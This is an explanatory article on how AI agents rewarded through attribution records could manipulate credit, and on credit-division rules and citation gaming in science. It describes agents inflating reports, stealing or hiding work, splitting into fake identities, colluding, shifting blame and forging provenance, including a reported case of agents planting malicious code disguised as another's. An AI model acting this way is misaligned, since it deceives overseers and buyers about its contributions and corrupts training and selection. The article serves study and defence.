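# Credit-claiming by AI agents that are rewarded through attribution records

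## What are attribution records, and how can an agent gain by manipulating them?

An attribution record is any stored statement of who did what that people or software use to decide credit, pay, selection or blame. Examples include the author list of a scientific paper, the change history of a software project, the log of an AI system's activity and the seller ratings in an online market. These records serve as a proxy for how much each participant contributed, which is hard to observe. Once rewards depend on the record, a participant can gain by altering it, or its own place in it, without doing better work. A credit-claiming exploit is an action by an AI agent that raises its recorded credit without a matching rise in its contribution.

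### Agents and their rewards

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model that works in a loop of planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the outcome. A program called the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. A multi-agent system contains several agents that can affect what the others do or know. These can all be instances of the same agent, each with its own context.

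Reid and colleagues consulted industry and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, except in coding, where a lead agent may hand sub-tasks to workers. AI developers report much larger teams. Moonshot, for example, gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents for its Kimi K2.5 system and 300 for the successor, according to Zhang's (2026) survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*.

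In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a program or a judge gives the attempt a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model so that the actions that preceded high rewards become more likely. If padded reports tend to precede higher rewards, training makes padding more common, whether or not the agent wants credit.

After deployment, reward takes the form of payment, selection and reuse. The software company Intercom charges for each request that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves; the price was 99 cents, according to a case study by the payments firm Stripe. A request counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom also charges $9.99 for each sales prospect that Fin matches to a client's criteria and passes on. The money goes to the vendor rather than the agent, but it gives the vendor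 a reason to keep, copy and tune whichever version of the agent has the most recorded resolutions.

Selection matters most in markets where agents hire other agents. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 66 million agent payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, totaling $6.1 million and averaging about nine cents each. At that price, nobody will investigate the seller by hand, so the buyer's software needs some kind of rating.

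### Why anyone has to divide a team's result

Suppose three agents work on a faulty program. Agent A writes a fix, and Agent B tests it and completes the part that A missed. Agent C only reformats files, changing spaces and line breaks. The program works again, and the customer pays a single sum for the repair.

If one company owns all three agents and cares only about the repair, it can leave the sum undivided. If the agents have three different owners, someone must split it. A developer who wants to train the agents has a related problem, usually called credit assignment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that when several agents are learning at once, it can be unclear whose actions caused a good or bad outcome.

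The simplest way to assign credit is to give every agent the team's full reward. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) shows that this pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but noisily, because each agent's update also depends on the luck of all the others. It also lets C free-ride, earning as much as A. Zhang's survey lists free-riding among five recurring failures of team training, and adds that one critical message can turn a 1,500-step run from failure to success and still get the same weight as routine messages.

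Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, measured behaviour close to free-riding in a trained pair of agents, in which the agent meant to do the reasoning often just copied or summarised its partner. They trace part of the cause to a term in the training formula that favours conversations with fewer turns, so the shared reward does not fully explain the behaviour.

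Rewarding only the agent whose work the system uses has a different flaw, which is that an agent can gain by learning to get picked, even when the system would do just as well without it. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, two agents answer the same question and a router picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time. When both answers are correct, the system would still answer correctly without the first agent, but that agent receives 80% of the reward on average.

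Other rules fall between these extremes and try to reward each agent for its contribution. Counterfactual credit, for example, is the team's result with an agent's contribution minus the result without it. The Shapley value averages an agent's added value over every order in which the team could have formed. In training runs with nine agents, Ben-Gal and Tong found that agents learned faster from a contribution signal than from a shared reward. With three agents, they found no clear difference between the signals.

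Some developers don't divide the reward among agents at all. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained organisations of up to nine agents, a "CEO" and its specialists, on one collective reward with no estimate of each agent's share. The average score on 16 benchmarks held out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. It probably helps that all the agents run on the same model weights, so whatever one specialist learns, the others learn too, and there is no separate agent C to enrich. This solution isn't available for agents with different owners.

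### Declared, captured and inferred

A declared record is written by the party it credits. For example, when a coding agent makes a commit (a saved set of changes to a project), it can fill in the author line itself, and common version-control software accepts whatever name it supplies.

The surrounding system makes a captured record as the work happens, outside the worker's control. In the organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained, each agent can view its teammates' full traces of actions and messages through a read-only channel. If C posts the message "I fixed the bug", a captured trace proves that C posted it, but not that C fixed the bug. For a similar reason, the audit method described in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) keeps three separate files: what the agent did, what it submitted, and what the grader evaluated and credited.

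Inferred credit is a share that a judge or a formula estimates afterwards. In *CANTANTE* (2026), a language model compares several runs of the same query and gives each agent a score between −1 and 1. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads the agents' whole interaction history and writes an assessment of each agent's credit. Such judges work from the other records, so if the history is full of C's remarks about its own importance, those remarks are part of the evidence.

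### Seven ways to manipulate the record

1. Inflating one's own entry. C cuts its reformatting into dozens of tiny commits, or writes a long report about it. Zhang describes the equivalents in training: where a judge scores messages, agents write longer ones, and where tool calls earn reward, agents make redundant calls.

2. Taking another's work. C copies A's fix and submits it first, or folds A's changes into one commit that carries only C's name.

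3. Splitting into several identities, also known as a false-name split. C registers as three agents and collects three shares, or uses the spare names to praise itself. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single model that poses as several sellers, and notes that manipulating a reputation is rational when identities cost little, as they do for language models. The prices are startling. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, cite a study of agent registries on three blockchains in which one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent past a trust threshold of 90 out of 100. Posting that rating cost between 0.27 and 5.5 cents. More than 98% of the feedback in those registries had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

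4. Trading credit. A thanks C for an "essential review" that never happened, and C returns the favour on the next job. If the pot is fixed, B pays for both.

5. Hiding others' contributions, or guarding one's own. A leaves B's tests out of the final summary. Or A keeps its fix in a private file until the moment of scoring, so that B can't build on it, which makes the repair itself slower or worse.

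6. Shifting blame. The repair fails, and C's report points to A's code. Where scores can go below zero, as in *CANTANTE*, escaping blame is worth as much as earning praise. One example in its instructions to the judge gives −1 to the agent that made an error and part of the blame to the critic that missed it.

7. Forging the record. The agent edits a log, changes a date or signs with someone else's name. The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) include agents that planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Those agents had conflicting instructions about a shared program and no credit at stake, so the episode shows that models can forge provenance (the evidence of where an output came from) and leaves open whether a credit rule would lead them to do it.

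Free-riding, in which an agent does little but receives an equal share of a team reward, is not by itself a credit-claiming exploit because the agent doesn't manipulate the record. It becomes one if the agent also acts to look busy.

The manipulations available to an agent depend on the type of record. A declared record is open to nearly all seven manipulations. Capture makes forgery much harder and theft easier to trace, but even a perfect log of three accounts does not reveal that one agent runs all of them. Inferred credit adds another target, the judge, whom an agent may be able to persuade without falsifying any entries.

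### The task can be done well and the credit still be wrong

Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward in a way that does not serve the purpose of the task. In the usual example, an agent rewrites the tests so that a broken program passes. The customer receives a broken program, and anyone who runs valid tests will discover the fault.

An agent can falsely claim credit without affecting the product. The repair by A, B and C works and passes every honest test, and the only error is that C's name appears in place of B's. The audit in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* checks whether a high score reflects real work. It does not count a copied label as inflation, for example, if the label earned nothing. A check of that sort could miss a working fix credited to the wrong agent, because the score is correct.

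The harm comes later. Training strengthens reformatting and weakens testing. The next buyer hires C for a job that C cannot do.

The two problems overlap. Under Intercom's definition, a customer who gives up in frustration and leaves can look the same as one who got help, so an agent that frustrated customers into leaving would improve its record while failing at the task. Zendesk, which sells a rival product, closes this loophole by waiting 72 hours for any follow-up and then having a language model judge the conversation. If the model does not find that the agent met the request, Zendesk records the case as a "contained" resolution instead of a "verified" one.

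### What science can and cannot teach

Scientists have long been rewarded through attribution records. A citation is a reference in one paper to another. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that year to what the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles it published in those two years. Researchers listed as a paper's authors claim credit for the work and accept responsibility for it.

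Hiring committees and funders have relied on these measures for decades, and no record of AI agents' work has a comparable history. In that time, researchers have found ways to exploit the measures, others have documented the exploits, and journals and databases have tried remedies whose results can be checked.

Agents differ from scientists in several ways, and some of these differences make it easier for agents to manipulate attribution records. Hammond and colleagues point out that software agents are easy to duplicate. An agent can therefore create many co-authors quickly, whereas inventing even one takes a scientist some effort and carries a risk. Reid and colleagues add that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal and liability do not deter them, so agents lack much of what keeps scientists honest.

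An agent team's run can sometimes be replayed with one contribution changed, whereas nobody can rerun a human research project with one collaborator missing. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message in a captured trace, let the team continue to the end and compare the rewards. This works when the trace contains everything that the later agents read. Developers can also retrain an agent to remove a bad habit from every copy at once, but retraining with a faulty credit rule can give every copy a bad habit.

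### The Cooperative AI Foundation's warning

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation on 26 August 2026, the foundation's research strategist, William Anderson, considers training in which several agents share a task and each is rewarded according to how much it seems to have contributed. Anderson argues that this gives agents an incentive to raise their apparent performance relative to the group, and so encourages free-riding, "egregious or deceptive credit-claiming", and attempts to obscure contributions so that other agents can't steal them. The example is automated research in which every agent can see the others' commits. Anderson thinks that adding another language model to watch for this behaviour won't solve the problem, because as long as the behaviour is rewarded, agents will face pressure to do it more subtly.

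This is a prediction. Anderson writes that "we might also see" such training, but that public information so far shows only sub-agents being trained to work under a lead agent. None of the incidents in the essay involved agents competing for credit. The argument is based on incentives, and it is stronger for deceptive claims and hidden work, which follow directly from rewarding apparent contribution, than for free-riding. Free-riding is more typical when everyone shares a reward equally. When the reward depends on judged contribution, free-riding should benefit an agent only if the judge is easy to fool.

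## Can any rule for dividing credit resist manipulation?

Even if nobody can fool the judge, and the judge knows exactly what each possible subset of the team would have achieved alone, an agent can still raise its pay by registering under two names, submitting copies of its own work, or agreeing with a partner on what to report. A rule that ignores the record altogether is immune to all of this but useless. In much of the theory, a useful rule has to give up the fixed pot, the requirement that payments add up to exactly what the team earned, to resist manipulation.

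### Counterfactual credit and the Shapley value

Let v(S) be the value that a group of agents S can produce without anyone else, and let N be the whole team. The counterfactual credit of agent i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds on joining over every possible order of joining, takes more work. For a team of n agents, it is

Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

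The sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i.

A $60 job requires a coder and at least one of two testers. The three agents can join in six possible orders. In four of them, the coder joins after a tester and completes the required team. In the other two, the coder joins first and the next tester completes it. The coder's Shapley value is therefore $40 and each tester's is $10. Counterfactual credit gives the coder $60 and each tester nothing, because the other tester could have stepped in.

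The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four properties listed in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020). It distributes exactly the total, gives interchangeable agents equal shares, gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything, and produces the same result whether two jobs are valued together or separately.

Counterfactual credit lacks the first of these properties. If two agents are both needed to produce a $1 result, removing either one loses the whole dollar, so each has a counterfactual credit of $1 and the payer owes $2. If either agent could have produced the result alone, removing one changes nothing, so the payer owes nothing.

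### What a fixed pot does to effort

A well-known result in economics suggests that some mismatch of this kind is unavoidable. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is a study of free-riding in teams. Its opening theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) states it, is that no contract that allocates all of a team's output to its members can induce them to choose efficient effort levels.

Suppose two agents split their proceeds equally, and one of them could run an extra test that costs 70 cents and adds $1 to the result. The test is worth running, but the agent would receive only 50 cents of the extra dollar, so it skips the test. An agent will make the right choice every time only if it keeps all of each extra dollar it produces. But if the shares always add up to the output, two agents can't both keep all of an extra dollar. In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border calls this version of the argument a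 "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which pay varies smoothly with output. A better proof also covers rules under which pay jumps.

The problem can be avoided if the members' payments don't have to add up to the team's total output. In a contract described in Baik's lecture slides, each member receives a fixed sum if the team reaches the efficient output and nothing if it falls short, and an outside party, the principal, keeps whatever the members forfeit. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners and workers are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the partners. A drawback is that the principal gains a lot when a team just misses its target.

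The theorem also assumes that members don't mind risk. If they are risk-averse, a contract that pays out everything can sometimes work by penalising all but one randomly chosen member whenever the team falls short. An agent trained to maximise its average reward is probably closer to risk-neutral.

Counterfactual credit satisfies the condition for efficient effort because what the team would have produced without an agent does not depend on that agent's effort. The agent is therefore credited with the full value of anything it adds. The mismatch between the sum of the credits and the team's total output does not matter during training, where rewards are only numbers, but if the agents' owners expect to be paid, someone has to cover the difference.

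### One party, several names

Members of a team in Holmstrom's model can shirk, but none of them can pose as several members. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines what happens when they can. It studies a market in training data, where sellers receive a share of the value their data adds to a model, but the arithmetic applies to any team.

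Two parties, P and Q, are both essential to a result worth 1, and neither can produce anything alone. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Now P divides its part between two identities, P1 and P2, so that the result requires P1, P2 and Q. A coding agent could do this by putting half of a fix under each name, so that neither half runs without the other. P1, P2 and Q now each have a Shapley value of 1/3, so P collects 2/3 without doing any extra work, and Q's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

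More generally, let n parties all be essential, and let one of them split into k identities. Its honest share is 1/n. After the split there are n + k − 1 essential identities, of which it owns k, so its share is k/(n + k − 1). Dividing the new share by the old one gives the gain:

nk / (n + k − 1)

If credit is divided equally among identities, one of two parties can increase its share by a factor of 4/3 by splitting into two identities. With ten parties, one that splits into five receives 36% of the credit instead of 10%. In a very large team, the factor approaches the number of identities a party uses, so a party with five identities earns almost five times as much.

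Each additional name adds less than the one before, so even a small registration fee limits how many are worth registering, though that limit can be high. If P and Q share a dollar and each extra identity costs one cent, P does best with nine identities. P then takes 90 cents, pays 8 cents in fees and keeps 82.

The owner gains from splitting here because the parts are worth something only together. If contributions simply add up, as when agents answer separate customers, each identity earns the value of its own part, so splitting doesn't raise the owner's total.

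Burnat and Davidson use the two-party example to prove that no rule can both pay each observed identity its exact Shapley value and guarantee that nobody gains by splitting. A rule that pays exact Shapley values must give P 1/2 in the honest game and 1/3 to each of P's two identities in the split game, so P gains 2/3 instead of 1/2 by splitting. The example uses only the values 0 and 1, so the result holds even when jobs can only succeed or fail.

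The theorem excludes one family of rules but leaves many others possible. Burnat and Davidson treat it as a limit on where Shapley values make sense, not a reason to abandon them. But the example applies to more than the Shapley formula. The three identities in the split game are interchangeable, so any rule that treats interchangeable identities equally and pays out the whole pot must give each of them 1/3. A rule can stop the split only if it uses information about who owns the identities, treats interchangeable identities unequally, or pays out more or less than the pot.

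The Banzhaf value takes the last of these approaches. It averages an agent's added value over all possible groups of the other agents, giving every group the same weight. The Shapley value instead gives every group size the same weight. When P and Q are both essential, P adds value to one of two possible groups (the one containing Q), so it scores 1/2. If P splits into two identities, each adds value to one of four groups and scores 1/4, so P's total is still 1/2. If it splits into three, each scores 1/8 and the total drops to 3/8. In this game, splitting never raises P's total, and splitting into three or more identities lowers it.

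However, the scores no longer add up to the full value. After the two-way split, P1, P2 and Q score 1/4 each, which leaves a quarter of the value unpaid. If the payer scales the scores up to distribute everything, each identity gets 1/3 and P again receives 2/3 in total. Burnat and Davidson warn that scaling can change whether splitting is profitable, and the Banzhaf results from their experiments are all unscaled.

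### Submitting the same work twice

Copying is a different kind of manipulation and requires a different calculation. Han and colleagues study submodular games, in which contributions overlap, so an agent adds less to a large group than to a smaller group inside it. For example, when three agents search the same program for faults, each agent that has already looked leaves fewer faults for the next to find. Han and colleagues assume that an exact copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original.

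Under the Shapley value, an agent in such a game provably never loses by copying itself, and usually gains. For example, suppose an agent adds 3 when it joins first, 2 when it joins second and 1 when it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. If it enters a copy under another name, whichever of the two arrives first collects the credit, and having two entries makes an early arrival more likely. The weights on 3, 2 and 1 shift from one third each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the agent's total rises to 7/3. The first copy brings the largest gain. As the agent adds more, one of them almost always comes first, and the total approaches 3, which is what the agent would be worth with no teammates.

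Under the Banzhaf value, an agent's total credit stays the same when it adds one copy of itself, and further copies push the total towards zero. Under counterfactual credit, a single copy reduces the total to zero, because the team loses nothing when only one of the two versions is removed.

The table compares the two manipulations. The left half shows P's total pay when P and Q are both essential to a result worth 1, and the right half shows the total pay of the agent in Han and colleagues' example.

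| Rule | One name | Split in two | Split in three | No copy | One copy | Very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2 | 7/3 | close to 3 |
| Banzhaf value (unscaled) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2 | 2 | close to 0 |
| Counterfactual credit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Counterfactual credit is the most robust of the three rules against copying and the least robust against splitting, because every essential identity collects the full value of the result. Its robustness to copying also lets a rival sabotage an honest agent by copying its work and submitting it. The team then no longer needs the original, so the honest agent's credit drops to zero. The rival earns no credit either, but the sabotage may be enough to win it the next job.

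Han and colleagues also construct a "robust Shapley value", which puts less weight on small groups, where an overlapping contribution looks most valuable. It removes the gain from copying, and the credit it assigns never adds up to more than the team's total, though it may add up to less. Altering the copies slightly helps a cheater only slightly. If each altered copy adds at most ε to a group that already contains another version, a cheater with k extra copies gains at most (k + 1)ε more than with exact copies.

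### Grouping identities before computing credit

Burnat and Davidson compute Shapley values for groups of matching items. Their method first links any two submitted items that evidence suggests are the same, such as matching files, near-identical texts or items with a common source label. Linked items form a group, and the method reduces each group to a standard version, for example by deleting duplicates. It then computes Shapley values with the groups as players and divides each group's payment among the identities in it. An owner gains nothing by splitting or copying if the manipulation leaves the groups and their standard versions unchanged and the final division gives the owner the same total share however many names it uses.

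The test of the method used an artificial classification task with eight data providers, each holding 60 examples. When one provider cheated by spreading duplicates over several identities, the ordinary Shapley value gave it total pay of 1.74 times what it earned honestly. Grouping reduced this to 0.96 times. Both figures were the same for near-duplicates.

When the cheater made a clean split, dividing its data among three identities with no overlap, the ordinary Shapley value gave it 1.60 times the honest share. Grouping by similarity or by source label gave it 1.61 times. Similarity grouping relies on items resembling each other, which the separate parts of the dataset did not. Only a version with access to the true owners reduced the figure to 1.00. Burnat and Davidson write that stopping clean splits in practice requires evidence from outside the work itself, such as linked accounts,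 patterns of behaviour, licence records or identity checks.

Loosening the similarity test to catch more cheating made the defence worse. At the loosest setting, the gain from a clean split rose to 1.84, higher than with no defence, because the method began to merge unrelated honest providers. If a group's members share its payment equally, a cheater grouped with one stranger gets half of it under one name and three quarters under three names. In a separate test on near-duplicates, Burnat and Davidson added errors on purpose. Wrongly merging 40% of unrelated pairs raised the gain to 2.46, against 1.71 for the undefended rule, while missing 40% of the true links raised it only to 1.13. With 20% wrong merges, dividing each payment according to the number of original items instead of equally lowered the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

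The right similarity threshold also differed between kinds of data. A strict threshold worked well for images. For news articles, a threshold of 0.90 removed the gain, but 0.95 restored nearly all of it. AI agents would probably make the threshold harder to tune, since two unrelated agents that run on the same model may write almost the same code.

When two accounts submit identical work, no calculation on the content of that work can show whether they belong to one owner or to two independent owners who happened to submit the same thing, because the record is exactly the same in both cases.

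### Letting the parties judge each other

The methods so far assume that someone can work out what each part of the team would have achieved on its own. Often nobody can, and the best information about who contributed what comes from the teammates, who all have a stake in the answer. de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, ask each party only how much the other parties deserve relative to one another. They look for a rule that is impartial, meaning that a party's report cannot change its own share. The rule must also respect consensus, meaning that if some division of the dollar agrees with every report, the parties get that division.

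With three parties, X, Y and Z, only one rule has both properties. Each pair has a single judge, so changing one report is always enough to bring all three into agreement. X's share cannot depend on X's report, so it must equal what X would get if X changed its report to agree with the other two. That fixes X's share at

1 / (1 + Y's estimate of Z relative to X + Z's estimate of Y relative to X)

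and the same argument fixes the other two shares. Suppose X considers Y and Z equally deserving, Y considers X and Z equally deserving, and Z thinks X deserves ten times as much as Y. The rule pays X 47.6 cents, Y 8.3 cents and Z 33.3 cents, and about 11 cents remain. If Z had rated X and Y equally, each party would have received a third and nothing would have remained. Z gets 33.3 cents either way, as impartiality requires.

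The parties cannot give the leftover money to one of themselves, because that party could then profit by reporting something that creates disagreement. De Clippel and colleagues prove that, with three parties, an impartial rule that respects consensus pays out the full dollar only when the reports agree.

With four or more parties, an impartial rule can pay out the whole dollar. It cuts the dollar into as many equal parts as there are parties and assigns a different party to receive the leftovers from each part. For each part, the rule ignores the recipient's report, uses the other reports to set the other parties' shares, and gives the recipient whatever is left. The recipient's report doesn't affect the leftovers, so the rule stays impartial. This method fails with three parties because ignoring one removes the only judge of the other two. With four, every pair still has at least one judge.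 If the reports nearly agree, the final division is close to the one they suggest.

Impartiality protects against a party acting alone, but not against a pact. Suppose that X, Y and Z all deserve equal shares, but X and Y agree to inflate each other's credit. X reports that Y deserves twice as much as Z, and Y reports that X deserves twice as much as Z, while Z honestly reports that X and Y deserve the same. All three reports are consistent with a division of 40, 40 and 20 cents, so the rule pays those amounts. No money is left over, and the reports show no sign of a dispute. X and Y might even be two names with one owner, who would have no need to negotiate. In a larger team, a rule that uses the median report should limit the effect of a pact between two parties, unless one owner has enough names to move the median.

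Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations*, call such rules "extremely susceptible to collusive behavior", and cite a study of student teams in which some members agreed to give each other identical ratings. They also object that a party whose report cannot affect its own share has no reason to judge carefully, even though it has no reason to lie.

### Impartiality, audits and rewards for the truth

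Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, review research on rules under which competitors judge one another. They group the defences against manipulation into impartiality, audits, and rewards for truthful reports, and note that a designer can combine all three.

There is ample evidence from people that credit rules need some defence against manipulation. In one workplace that Olckers and Walsh describe, employees marked down colleagues who were competing for the same promotion and tended to mark up colleagues who weren't. In a laboratory study, participants counted and rated the letters that others had prepared for posting. When these reports decided who won a bonus, participants undercounted the letters and lowered the quality ratings. They relied more on lowering the ratings, where a lie is harder to prove. People are not always good at manipulating reports. In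 another experiment, many participants reversed their true ranking of their peers, which didn't help them, but most found the best strategy after some practice and nudging. Software agents that go through many training rounds would get much more practice.

Most of the theory concerns impartial rules. One common technique divides participants into groups and lets each group judge only members of the others. Colluders in the same group then cannot help each other, though colluders in different groups still can. Requiring the prize to be awarded causes a problem here too. No impartial rule that must choose exactly one winner from the competitors' own nominations can both always elect someone whom everybody else nominates and never elect someone whom nobody nominates. If the prize may go unawarded, an impartial rule can do both by naming a winner only when someone receives more than half of the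 nominations. Olckers and Walsh doubt that any rule can prevent every form of collusion.

Audits compare some of the reports with the facts. One version takes less work because it checks only the cases in which reports conflict, and the threat of a check may be enough to keep people honest. But colluders avoid conflicting reports, and a conflict doesn't prove that anyone lied, because honest people make mistakes. In another version, proposed for large courses, a teacher marks a few assignments in advance and mixes them in with those that students grade, without telling the students which ones they are.

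Rewards for truthful reports are useful when nobody can check the facts. Carvalho and Larson's rule adds a bonus or penalty to each agent's share, depending on how well its rating of a teammate matches another agent's rating of the same teammate. To keep total payments equal to the pot, the rule subtracts from each agent's score an average of other agents' scores that the agent cannot influence, which requires at least four agents. In their example, four agents divide 100 units and all tell the truth. The ratings alone would give them about 27, 11, 36 and 25 units, but after the adjustment they receive about 24, 8, 39 and 29. Two honest agents lose three units each because their ratings happened not to match those of other agents. Telling the truth still earns each agent the most on average, provided that the agents are strangers with no prior opinion of one another.

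That condition is doubtful for AI agents. Copies of one model are likely to give similar ratings whether or not they have examined the work, so a rule that rewards agreement could reward them merely for sharing a habit. Olckers and Walsh describe the same weakness in people, who may report what they expect others to say when they believe the consensus will be biased.

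## How have citation counts been manipulated?

Few people check the references behind citation counts. An author lists the works that a paper draws on, the publisher passes the list to databases, and the databases count the entries. The person who records the credit is usually not the person who receives it, so a citation should still be harder to inflate than an agent's report on its own work. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), from Retraction Watch, a news site that covers misconduct in science, describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Such a reference may be a language model's error rather than an attempt to gain credit, but any editor or reviewer who looked it up would have found nothing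 there.

The citation databases Web of Science (Clarivate) and Scopus (Elsevier) cover selected journals, whereas Google Scholar counts references in almost any document its software finds online. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked faculty at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities which counts they use. Most respondents considered citations when evaluating candidates for jobs or promotion, and more than 60% of those relied mainly on Google Scholar. Only 574 people replied to more than 30,000 emails, so the percentages may be quite inaccurate, but a database with very little checking evidently influences some careers.

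### Citing oneself

Authors can raise their own citation counts without anyone's help by citing themselves, since they write their own reference lists. They often have good reason to do so, because most research builds on earlier work by the same people. A reviewer may object to an irrelevant reference, but no general rule limits the number of self-citations. Self-citations are publicly visible because the same name appears on both papers.

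Journals can raise their impact factors by heavily citing their own recent articles. Each year Clarivate withholds the impact factors of journals whose citation patterns it considers distorted, and lists those journals publicly. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, compared those lists with an open database of 1.96 billion citations. Of 85 listings for excessive self-citation, 59 were in the top 5% of their year by share of self-citations, but only 9 were in the top 1%. In the open data, many journals that Clarivate did not list cited themselves more heavily than most of those it listed.

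To test how far one person could take self-citation, Ibrahim and colleagues invented an author at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news that cited only one another. They could not post the articles on arXiv, which requires a new user to have an email address from a credible research institution or an endorsement from another scientist. But Authorea and OSF approved them after two days, and ResearchGate published them immediately. Google Scholar then listed the invented author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, as the 36th most cited researcher on fake news. Twenty papers produce those totals if each cites the other 19, so the number of citations grows roughly with the square of the number of papers. Some of the counted references were to nonexistent papers attributed to the invented author.

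Authorea deleted the articles and the account two weeks after the articles appeared, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations. Someone who wanted to hide the evidence could therefore upload a paper, wait for the count to rise and then delete it.

### Demanding citations from others

Editors and reviewers can make publication harder for an author who leaves out the references they want, even though they can't edit the reference list themselves. Only the editor in charge can check such a request, and that editor may be the one making it. In the published paper, the added references look like the author's own choice. The evidence is in the review, which many journals keep confidential. Where journals do publish reviews, repeated wording can expose a reviewer who makes the same demand many times.

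*Uncovering a "citation ring"* (Fisch, 2026) describes accusations against a computer scientist who published more than 440 articles in ten years and had over 23,000 citations by 2025. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville, studied the editors' names that publishers print with their articles. She concluded that the scientist and various co-authors passed review assignments among themselves and then insisted that authors cite the group's work, a practice she calls "coercive citation". The scientist categorically denies any coordination or pressure. Anyone can check who edited which article, but the names alone are not enough to determine whether the group coordinated over citations.

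### Trading citations, and citation stacking

Two researchers can also agree to cite each other. No one else needs to know, and the citations look like those of honest colleagues in a small field, who have good reason to cite each other often. Ibrahim and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to tell with certainty whether an author cited out of need or to game the system.

The pattern is easier to see between journals. In citation stacking, one journal (the donor) publishes an unusual number of references to another (the recipient), which may or may not cite the donor heavily in return. An impact factor counts only citations to articles from the previous two years, so a concentration of references to those years can be a sign of stacking. In one pair that Clarivate listed for 2023, 99.5% of the references from *Optik* to the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* were to articles from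 those two years.

That pair also shows why stacking is hard to detect automatically. The leading open method, CIDRE, uses a statistical model to predict how often each journal should cite each other journal, then looks for groups whose members exchange too many citations. The excess citations made up 83% of those the Ukrainian journal received but less than 6% of those *Optik* gave, because *Optik* is much larger. CIDRE drops journals with such a small share of excess citations, and without the donor, no group is left. When Mohasel Arjomandi ran CIDRE on 15 pairs that Clarivate had named, it found none. Lowering the threshold for donors didn't help, because the pairs then merged into groups of up to thousands of journals. In some of the other pairs, the donor's publisher had not deposited its reference lists, so there was nothing to detect.

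The test works better when it looks only at the journals receiving citations. A version that flags any journal with a large share of excess citations caught 10 of 28 journals (36%) that Clarivate had listed for stacking, compared with 3.4% of all 29,611 journals examined. Part of the difference comes from size, since larger journals are flagged more often, but the listed journals were still five times as likely to be flagged as journals of similar size. Some flags came years before the listing. *Granular Computing* was flagged every year from 2016 to 2020, and Clarivate listed it in 2023. However, the method has not yet been shown to predict listings. Mohasel Arjomandi fixed the flags before opening the lists for 2024 and 2025, and only one of six newly listed journals had been flagged, which could easily be chance.

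A rate of 3.4% also means about 1,000 flagged journals, of which Clarivate had listed only a dozen for stacking. Either Clarivate misses a great deal or most flags have innocent explanations, and the citation data are not enough to tell which. Mohasel Arjomandi writes that flags "mark anomalous citation patterns, not misconduct", and gives the example of a scientific society whose main journal often cites its companion. Reading individual papers would not help much either, because nobody would notice one surplus reference. In the flagged pairs, a typical citing paper contained about two references to the recipient, compared with 1.3 in similar unflagged pairs, and its title had less in common with the titles it cited.

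### Buying citations

A citation sale usually involves a buyer, a broker and an author who adds the references. The buyer does not work on the citing paper. The payment does not appear in the citation data, and the only check is whatever review the citing journal carries out.

Ibrahim and colleagues collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles by following links between co-authors. They found 1,016 authors whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in a single year, with the jump making up at least a quarter of the author's total. For 114 of them, at least one paper cited 18 or more of their works. The team then matched each of five of the most extreme cases with an author who had a similar field, career length, output and citation count.

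The ten papers that cited the first of these authors most heavily all cited the same 45 works. The team examined 50 papers citing the five authors, and in 18 of them the references to the author appeared only in the bibliography. On average, 96% of the five authors' citations from their peak year were missing from Scopus, compared with 43% for the matched authors. These findings are hard to explain innocently, but they do not show who arranged the citations. They also do not show how common the practice is, because the team deliberately looked for the worst cases.

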